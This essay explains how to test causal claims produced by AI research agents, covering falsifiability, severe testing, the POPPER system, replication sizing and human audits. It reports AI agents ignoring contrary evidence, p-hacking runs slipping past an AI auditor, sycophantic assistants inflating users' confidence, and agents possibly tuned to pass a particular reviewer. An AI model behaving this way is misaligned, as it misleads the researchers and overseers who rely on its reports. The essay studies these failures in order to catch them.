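A vague mechanism can also make a claim hard to prove wrong. Suppose an agent says a supplement "restores balance" in the immune system. It could count either a fall or a rise in a marker of inflammation among users as support, reading a fall as balance returning and a rise as the immune system waking up. To make the explanation testable, the agent has to name the marker and the direction and rough size of the expected change before anyone measures it.

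Other claims lose their content gradually, as the agent adds exceptions. When the supplement fails in men, the agent says it works in women. When it fails in younger women, the agent says it works in older ones, and later only in those with a poor diet. If each exception removes half of the remaining people, the claim now covers an eighth of the original group. Testing the exceptions also requires new data, because the agent derived them from the existing data.

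A causal graph can also be untestable with survey data. Suppose an agent's graph has an arrow from the supplement to the level of a nutrient in the blood, another from that level to heart disease, and no others. Users and non-users with the same blood level should have the same risk of heart disease, and if they don't, the graph is wrong. If the agent adds an arrow between every pair of variables, the graph no longer implies that any two of them are independent, so it fits any pattern of association the survey could show. Such a graph may be true, and an experiment could still contradict the direction of its arrows, but the agent can't say that the survey supports it.

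### Popper's criterion and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains this with his comparison of Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted a different shift in starlight passing the Sun than Newton's did, so Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during a 1919 eclipse could have refuted Einstein. Popper thought that no observation could refute Freud's theory. If a man pushes a child into the water, a follower of Freud can blame a repressed desire, and if another man dives in to save the child, the follower can say that he redirected the same desire.

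Popper's falsifiability criterion is useful for editing an agent's claims, though he didn't consider unfalsifiable statements meaningless and thought some could become testable later. "There are people whom the supplement helps" has the same form as "unicorns exist", so no number of failed searches can disprove it. A testable version would be "The supplement lowers the five-year risk of heart disease in adults over 50 by at least a tenth."

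A claim can be falsifiable and still have passed only easy tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore asks how demanding a test was. In Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, a claim has passed a severe test if it meets two requirements:

- the data agree with the claim
- if the claim were false, it would probably not have passed the test so well

The supplement claim meets the first requirement. On the second, it does moderately well against chance but very badly against confounding. If there were no real effects, a search of 60 independent tests would give at least one p-value of 0.0035 or lower only about 19% of the time. But if the supplement did nothing and exercise produced the whole gap between 6% and 8%, a survey of this size would still give a significant result about 83% of the time.

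Ruling out one rival explanation isn't enough either. In an example Mayo discusses, seeing a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it hardly tests the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white, because many other percentages remain possible. Similarly, an agent that rejects "no association" hasn't ruled out exercise as the explanation.

Some Bayesian statisticians reject the second requirement. They argue that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, not on how anyone came to test that hypothesis. Mayo objects that an analyst who has seen the data can always construct a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. A Bayesian can answer by giving such hypotheses a low prior probability. But then the person checking an agent has to know which hypotheses were constructed to fit the data, which again means reading the trace.

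### What to do when a prediction fails

A trial of the supplement might find no benefit because the supplement doesn't work, or because the participants didn't take their pills, the pills had gone stale or the trial was too short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, hypotheses have observable consequences only in combination with other beliefs about the world, so a failed prediction typically doesn't show which belief to give up. This is the main objection to Popper's criterion, and it goes back to Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

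Popper accepted that scientists may blame a background assumption for a failed prediction, as long as the new explanation makes new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper contrasted these astronomers with Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying what else should follow.

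"The participants didn't take their pills" is a legitimate explanation because blood tests could disprove it. "The supplement works only in people who believe in it" is legitimate only if someone says how to measure belief and then runs another trial. An agent can write ten such explanations in a minute, so it is best to list the background assumptions before the trial and attach a check to each, such as a blood test for pill-taking. Any explanation added later is a new claim and needs new data.

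### Naming the refuting result in advance

A person can turn these ideas into a short procedure:

1. Have the agent state, before it sees the new data, what result would make it withdraw the claim.
2. Calculate how likely that result would be if the claim were false, for each way in which it might be false.
3. Calculate how likely the same result would be if the claim were true.
4. Run the test only if the refuting result is much more likely when the claim is false.

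Suppose the agent offers to withdraw the supplement claim unless a new survey of 5,600 adults gives a 95% interval entirely below 1. The chance of withdrawal is only about 17% if exercise explains the whole gap, and exactly the same if the supplement really cuts the risk from 8% to 6%, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. If the agent instead compares users and non-users with the same exercise habits, the chance of withdrawal becomes about 97% if exercise explains the gap and 24% if the supplement does.

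Agents often don't test whether a claim could be proved wrong unless someone asks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that trained scientists routinely ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong, and that current agents don't do so reliably. The largest study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of traces, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Some tasks mainly required following a set procedure, which leaves less to revise, but agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces even on tasks that called for testing hypotheses. The three models studied are now old, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the traces.

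A simple prompt can help models test their guesses. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven model set-ups a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" from 2, 4, 6 and then tests only triples such as 8, 10, 12 will never discover that the rule is "going up". The models often made this mistake. Prompts to consider opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six set-ups that reason before answering. Among the other five, the prompt to consider opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, while the prompt to track two rules lowered it to 13%.

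It also matters whether different data could have changed the agent's answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited biological datasets so that they supported a different answer from the original. Claude agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave the answer supported by the edited data in only 61% of runs. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised this rate from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge also influenced their answers.

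A person can try this on the supplement claim by swapping the labels of users and non-users in a copy of the survey and renaming the supplement "exposure A". An agent that still reports protection can't have based its conclusion on the data.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, required an agent to record a probability for each hypothesis and attach new evidence whenever it changed one. The agent could call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have judged those hypotheses well or tested them too gently, and the record can't show which. A person should therefore choose the tests for the claims that the agent rates most probable.

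### POPPER and betting e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that automates a series of tests. It works as follows:

1. A design agent derives a measurable implication of the claim and proposes a test. It sees the names and descriptions of the data columns but not the data.
2. Another model scores how relevant the test is to the claim, and the system discards tests with low scores.
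3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into a betting e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches a threshold, the system declares the claim validated. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a set limit.

A betting e-value (unrelated to the confounding E-value) is the payout from a bet of 1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that make the average payout at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. The bettor puts the whole payout on the next test, so the payouts multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the hypothesis only when the running payout reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, whenever the bettor decides to stop. Lindon, of Netflix, argues that such methods suit agents because agents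 peek at accumulating data and follow up borderline results.

POPPER's conversion uses a constant κ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance:

- betting e-value = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ at 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ √p. Three tests might go like this:

| Test | p-value | Betting e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 20.8 |

The product passes 20 at the third test, although that test wasn't significant on its own. A p-value above 0.25 lowers the product, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The conversion is cautious, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20. The supplement's p-value of 0.0035 gives only about 8.5, even if we ignore the other 59 analyses.

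In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1.0, the second 0.0088, and the fourth 0.00047. The third failed to run. The reported product is 30.8, about half of what the three p-values give on their own, so the failed test seems to have counted as a p-value of 1.

### When the product is valid

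The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- **Implication:** if the null hypothesis for the main claim is true, the null hypothesis for every test must be true as well.
- **Fresh information:** each p-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen. They have to choose each test without looking at the data it will use, and their training must be independent of those data.
- **Stopping:** the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

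The first condition can easily fail, as in the supplement example. If exercise explains the gap between users and non-users, it is true that the supplement has no effect but false that the two groups do not differ. Three such surveys could produce the p-values in the table, and the system would validate a false claim even though its arithmetic was correct.

Overlapping data can break the second condition. If an agent runs nearly the same test on the same adults three times and gets a p-value of 0.01 each time, the product of the e-values is 125, although there is only enough evidence for an e-value of 5. Training is another weak point, because POPPER's biological databases are public and the model may have read about their contents. Each p-value must also come from a suitable test, and Miao and colleagues found with P-Bench that agents often fail to choose one on hard problems.

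### How well POPPER worked

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields and on claims that particular genes regulate two immune signals. They created false claims by shuffling the data columns. They allowed a false positive rate of 10%, so the threshold was 10 rather than the 20 required for a 5% rate.

| Claims | False positives | Power | False positives without the relevance check | False positives with Fisher's method |
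|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research in six fields | 10.3% | 64% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58% | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59% | 30.0% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method is an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and doesn't allow for stopping early. The relevance check made the biggest difference on the gene claims, where irrelevant tests often gave significant results. But the check is imperfect, since it rated about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

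One false positive concerned the gene RAB39A. The design agent proposed a sensible test of whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect the gene's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The p-value was highly significant, but it doesn't show that the gene regulates interleukin-2.

These error rates apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 claims was 78%, so the statistics can't protect against an agent that designs bad tests. Shuffling the columns removes any confounding along with the real effect, so the rates in the table show how POPPER handles chance, but not how it would handle the supplement claim.

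Nine biologists and bioinformaticians also tested interleukin-2 claims. Their error rate and power didn't differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The comparison used only nine true and nine false claims, so it could have missed a large difference in accuracy.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the claim itself. If it fails to reject the null hypothesis, its summary agent has instructions to call the claim false. With power of about 60%, it would call about four in ten true claims false. A "validated" claim may also be false. If there were one true claim for every ten false ones, a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% would lead POPPER to validate 60 true claims for every 100 false ones.

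### Two agents with opposite goals

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, doubt that more analysis can ever settle such claims. They gave two agents the same American health survey data from 2017 and 2018. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B had to find no association. Both had to make defensible choices. The table shows the change in a 27-point depression score for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood:

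| Agent | Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | More vitamin D, fewer symptoms |
| B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | No association |

A and B reached opposite conclusions, but their estimates are compatible because B's interval contains A's estimate. B's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small association. Even in A's result, an increase of 50 nanomoles would go with a fall of only about 0.2 points. The prompts also specified many of the choices. A had to use the survey's weights and adjust for a long list of traits, while B had to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much defensible choices can change a conclusion than of what agents do without such instructions.

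Fa and Culjak argue that repeated work on a computer program can rule out faulty versions, but reanalyzing the same health data only adds more plausible explanations. They conclude that only experiments, controls and replications reliably narrow these down, and that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

Repeated analysis can't decide between explanations that agree on the recorded variables, as in a supplement survey that didn't record exercise. But requiring an experiment for every causal claim is too strict. Eddington only observed how starlight bends near the Sun, and his measurements could still have refuted Einstein's theory. Few people would call the link between smoking and lung cancer a mere hypothesis, even though no trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking.

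Natural experiments can also narrow the possible explanations. If a health service had already sent out vouchers at random, as in the earlier example, an agent could use that assignment without running a new experiment. Existing data can also help if they include something the rival explanations predict differently, such as deaths before the flu season in the vaccine study. The SCORE teams' tests on unused existing datasets also failed to confirm about half of the papers they covered.

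A causal claim should be judged by whether the data could have contradicted it and whether someone chose the test before looking at the data. Fa and Culjak seem to accept part of this, since they also want agents to run checks on existing data that a false conclusion would be expected to fail. Their proposal is sensible because an agent that can produce an analysis with very little effort can also try to refute it with very little effort, so there is little excuse for a paper without such attempts.

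### Choosing a test that separates the explanations

To choose the next study, a person can list the rival explanations and what each predicts for each possible study. For the supplement, suppose there are three: it prevents heart disease, exercise explains the gap, or people stop taking it once a doctor diagnoses them. The table gives the predicted risk ratios.

| Study | The supplement works | Exercise explains it | Patients stop taking it |
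|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the survey | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Repeat it and compare people with the same exercise habits | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Follow healthy adults who start taking it and healthy adults who don't | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Randomized trial | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating the survey is useless because all three explanations predict the same result. Only the trial can distinguish the first explanation from both others, but it is by far the most expensive option.

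A good way to compare the studies is to divide the gap between the two predictions by each study's expected standard error, and then consider cost. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 0.75 and 1.00 is 0.29. A new survey of 5,600 adults that records exercise would have a standard error of about 0.108, putting the predictions 2.7 standard errors apart. In a trial of the same size, they would be 2.9 standard errors apart. The survey would distinguish the effect of the supplement from that of exercise almost as well as the trial, so it makes sense to do it first, because a ratio near 1 would save the cost of the trial.

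If the ratio stays near 0.75, the trial is still necessary, because the table includes only the explanations someone thought of. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) warns that automated discovery tends to confuse how to collect data efficiently with what the data are testing. An agent can choose the best study for distinguishing three explanations when a fourth is true. Randomization protects against confounders that nobody listed, which is a reason to prefer it even when a cheaper study distinguishes the known explanations equally well.

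### How large a replication must be

The size of a replication depends on the smallest effect that it should be able to detect. If r₁ is the risk without the supplement and r₂ the risk with it, a trial needs roughly:

- adults per group = (1.96 + z)² × (r₁ × (1 − r₁) + r₂ × (1 − r₂)) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and z is 0.84 for a power of 80% or 1.28 for 90%.

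| Risk without the supplement | Risk with it | Adults per group, 80% power | Adults per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 2,550 | 3,400 |
| 8% | 7% | 10,900 | 14,600 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 14,400 |

The first row uses the agent's estimate unadjusted, which is usually a mistake because effects in the large replication projects were often half the published size or less. The second row uses half the effect and requires more than four times as many people. The third row matters because the survey counted everyone who already had heart disease, whereas a trial counts new cases. If only 2% of the comparison group fall ill during the trial, even the full 25% reduction in risk requires about 14,400 people per group.

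The trial needs even more people if some participants don't take their pills. If a fifth of the supplement group never take them, the average effect shrinks to 80% of its size, and the trial needs about 1.6 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.8²).

A replication should also be large enough to refute the claim. Suppose doctors would recommend the supplement only if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point. The agent could agree to withdraw the claim if the 95% interval excluded a reduction that large. With 14,600 people per group and observed risks of 8.0% without the supplement and 7.9% with it, the interval would run from a reduction of 0.7 points to an increase of 0.5, and the agent would have to withdraw the claim. With the same risks but only 2,800 people per group, as in the original survey, the interval would run from a reduction of 1.5 points to an increase of 1.3, and the agent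 could keep the claim.

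## Dividing the checks between people and AI reviewers

Checking a claim often costs far more than producing it. Reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026). *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal. That is more than 200 times the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid for an agent's analysis, so people have to leave most of the checking to programs and AI reviewers.

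A sensible rule is to give each check to the cheapest reviewer whose mistakes someone would notice. A program suits any check whose answer it can calculate. An AI reviewer suits a check where it can point to a line of code or a log entry, because a person can open the file and verify the finding. Checks that depend on facts outside the files need a person who knows the subject.

| Reviewer | Checks | Main weakness |
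|---|---|---|
| Program | Compare checksums and row counts, rerun the code, match numbers to outputs, correct for the number of tests, apply the decision rule | Accepts a correct calculation of the wrong quantity |
| AI reviewer with the trace | Compare the code with the plan, count the comparisons, find dropped analyses, suggest other specifications and confounders | Misses some faults and flags some sound work |
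| Person who knows the subject | Choose the estimand, decide which specifications are defensible and which confounders are plausible, judge whether the result makes sense | Slow and expensive |

The AI reviewer needs the trace, because the one Luo and colleagues tested did little better than chance without it. But the auditor Bertran and colleagues used had the full record and still passed 43% of the runs in which the agent was told to p-hack.

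Some checks need both a program and an AI reviewer. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) argues that failures to reproduce a result are more common than fabrication and come from unstated choices, such as how to treat missing values. It describes a system that writes code, runs it and revises it when the output doesn't match the published result. Repeated revision can recover an unstated choice, but it may also find a wrong choice that happens to give the published result, so a person should see every version the system tried.

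### A clinical analysis in five stages

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) tested where an agent needs supervision, using public data from a study of wet age-related macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The methods section shows that the abstract's figure of 7,802 patients is actually the number of eyes.

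The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in three modes that ranged from ordinary chat to largely independent work on a computer. It did each of three tasks three times in each mode, for 27 runs. The tasks were to propose research questions, to write and carry out a plan for a given aim, and to carry out a plan that the researchers had written.

| Stage | What went well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
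| Proposing questions | 18 questions, rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance | Rated 3.0 for novelty, and the newer ideas often needed missing data |
| Writing a plan | All nine plans chose suitable methods | Some were vague about important variables |
| Selecting the sample | With the researchers' plan, seven of eight completed runs matched the original sample | With the agent's own plan, seven of nine runs lost the same 184 eyes |
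| Running the models | The simplest survival estimates were nearly identical in all 17 completed runs | Five runs gave a main estimate 7% to 15% below the original |
| Writing up | Nearly all the numbers matched the logs | Two of 17 summaries had clinically meaningful errors |

A good plan didn't guarantee good code. In one of its two best plans, the agent left the number of injections out of the model, but then included it in the code. Its least specific plan still led to the right sample and a nearly exact estimate. When the researchers wrote the plan themselves and explained why injections should stay out, the agent still included them in every run that used the data structure they had asked for. Someone therefore has to compare the plan with the model's formula line by line. An AI reviewer could do this, since a person can confirm each mismatch in seconds.

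Repeating the analysis didn't expose the errors either. The code dropped the 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality, such as "more than" where it needed "at least", and the agent made this mistake in all six runs in the two less independent modes. Someone comparing those runs would have seen them all agree on the wrong sample. Counting the rows would have revealed the problem if a person had first worked out the expected number.

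In one run, the agent reversed the direction of a result and wrote that eyes with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. A program that compared the text with the log would have passed this claim because the two matched, but a clinician would have been suspicious immediately.

The original analysis wrongly treated two eyes from the same patient as independent, and several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. The agent also ignored the pairing, and no run tested the assumption until Wu and colleagues asked for such checks. It then ran them in 17 of 18 cases, so the plan should request them explicitly. The study was small, covering one dataset and one AI model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But comparing an agent's code with its plan is easy enough to do every time.

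### Human teams with and without AI

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

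| Measure | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% figure is badly out of date, and agents can now do most routine reproduction. The teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, often passing files and error messages between themselves and the model by hand. In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code correctly reproduced 93% of results by itself, although on a different and more carefully selected set of papers.

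AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, even though they could do everything the human-only teams could and also use ChatGPT. A major error is one that could change the estimates, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show why AI-assisted teams missed more errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time writing prompts instead of reading the code themselves. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their times did not differ significantly from those of human-only teams. Newer models would probably find more errors, but they might also make people less inclined to look for errors themselves. To guard against this, a person can look for errors in the most important parts of the code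 before opening the AI review, then compare their findings with the AI's.

### Errors in published economic theory

Mathematical errors should be easier for AI to demonstrate than confounding, because one counterexample can refute a theorem. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested several models on four published papers with errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct.

One was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole. It has been cited more than 2,000 times, but its faulty proposition went unnoticed for about 40 years. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a paid checking service called Refine all initially accepted the result as correct or essentially correct. ChatGPT Pro recognised the gap once Toda asked about the faulty step, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Gemini kept defending the proposition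 until Toda uploaded the paper that refuted it.

ChatGPT Pro did much better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. From the opening prompt alone, it found the error in a proof, gave a counterexample to the faulty step and proved the original statement correctly. Toda's overall conclusion, that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, seems too harsh for this case. However, the prompt specified which proposition to check, and a correction had been public since 2023, so it may have been in the model's training data.

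The Tirole refutation had circulated as a working paper since July 2025, but ChatGPT Pro probably didn't just recall it, because the model first accepted the result and later built a different counterexample. Stronger models have come out since, and they may find such errors with less help.

A person can often verify an AI reviewer's objection quickly, but an approval gives them nothing specific to verify. Asking the reviewer narrow questions is therefore more useful than asking broad ones. For the supplement analysis, "Why does the code drop these 400 adults?" is better than "Is this analysis correct?"

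### Judging which research is worth pursuing

Someone also has to decide which of the surviving claims deserve an expensive replication. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related skill, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

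The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Because there are so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

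The gap between people and models may be smaller or larger than these numbers suggest. The right answers are researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. People also found the task difficult, since their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A longer review might help both the researchers and the model.

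A model's general ability may not be a good guide to this sort of judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

Novelty isn't a good reason to move an agent's idea up the queue either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing the source, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the published papers on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were more likely to be weak than overlooked.

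### When the reviewer agrees with its user

The person overseeing an agent usually uses AI too, and an agreeable assistant can make a wrong idea seem well tested. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to find the hidden rule in a version of Wason's number game, with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. An ordinary model made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic.

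Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers going up" when the rule is just "numbers going up", and the assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. If the assistant had drawn the example at random from everything that fits the rule, three even numbers would be about eight times as likely under the player's rule as under the real one, so the player would be right to become more confident. But if the assistant chose the example to fit the player's guess, the numbers would have been even under either rule, and the player would have learned nothing about which is right.

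An overseer who asks an AI reviewer to confirm that exercise explains the supplement result can make the same mistake. Asking the reviewer for the best evidence against each explanation, without revealing a preference, is safer.

Some evidence is more positive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an ordinary model improved people's accuracy on questions with an objectively correct answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. It also made their choices more alike, though a more sycophantic version did so less. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since an assistant may help people choose a known answer but hinder their search for an explanation they haven't considered. Confidence rose in both experiments, so an overseer who feels surer after talking to an AI reviewer shouldn't count that feeling as evidence.

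### Screening 1,000 claims

Suppose agents produce 1,000 causal claims, of which 100 are true. An AI screen passes 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. This leaves 90 true claims and 270 false ones, so only 25% of the 360 remaining claims are true.

A second check passes 85% of the remaining true claims. It might pass only 10% of the remaining false claims if it works independently of the AI screen, but 70% if it tends to miss the same errors. The last column shows how many true claims a person could expect to find by thoroughly auditing 50 randomly chosen surviving claims.

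| Checks so far | True claims left | False claims left | Share true | True claims in 50 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 5 |
| AI screen | 90 | 270 | 25% | 12 or 13 |
| AI screen and an independent second check | 76 or 77 | 27 | 74% | 37 |
| AI screen and a second check with the same blind spots | 76 or 77 | 189 | 29% | 14 |

These pass rates are invented, but the 25% isn't unusually pessimistic. Luo and colleagues tested a reviewer that passed 70% of sound projects and about 22% of flawed ones when it had the logs and code. If it did equally well on these claims, 26% of the claims it passed would be true.

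After an AI screen passes 30% of the false claims, a second check by a similar reviewer can pass 70% of those, because they are mostly claims that reviewers of its kind find convincing. Using a model from another company for the second check may help, but in *CausalVerify*, models from two companies made the same mistake about which data to include.

Giving the second reviewer different evidence is more promising than only changing its model. For example, one reviewer could rerun the analysis without seeing the report while another looks for negative controls. A short conversation with a dietitian could stop a supplement claim even if many AI reviewers had approved it using only the survey data.

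Some audits have to be random because nobody knows the real pass rates in advance. In a deep audit, a person works through a claim from the raw data to the study design. Suppose the person audits 20 random claims that passed both checks and judges each one correctly. About 15 should be true if the checks are independent, but only about six if the checks tend to miss the same errors. Trusting the second check only if at least 11 of the claims are true would be the right decision about 98% of the time in either case.

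If people audit only the claims that look suspicious, they can't estimate how many convincing ones are false. Random audits allow that estimate, and they also guard against an AI reviewer gradually becoming less reliable. Developers may adjust an agent until its reports pass a particular reviewer, which would raise the pass rate even if the claims hadn't improved.

Auditing rejected claims is much less productive. Only 10 of the 640 claims that fail the AI screen are true, so 50 random audits would find, on average, fewer than one. It takes less work to estimate how often the screen rejects true claims by submitting some that people already know to be true.

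### Who answers for a claim

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its work. The human authors are therefore responsible for overseeing the agent carefully, disclosing what it contributed, and answering questions about the research from other scientists and the public.

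To check the supplement claim, readers would need the model's name and version, all the prompts, the dated plan and the traces of every run, including discarded runs. A sentence such as "We used AI in the analysis" doesn't give them enough information. The paper should also state whether a program, an AI reviewer or a person carried out each check, and name the person. If a trace contains private medical records, the researchers can publish a redacted copy and give auditors access to the original.

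A trace helps only if someone reads enough of it to see who contributed what. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues required the teams that used ChatGPT to hand over their full conversations. Toda published links to the transcripts but warned that someone who skimmed them might conclude that ChatGPT Pro would have found the errors on its own. The order of the messages shows that ChatGPT Pro first endorsed Tirole's proof and changed its verdict only after a person questioned the faulty step.

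Accountability also depends on how much work each person puts their name to. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* explains that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.
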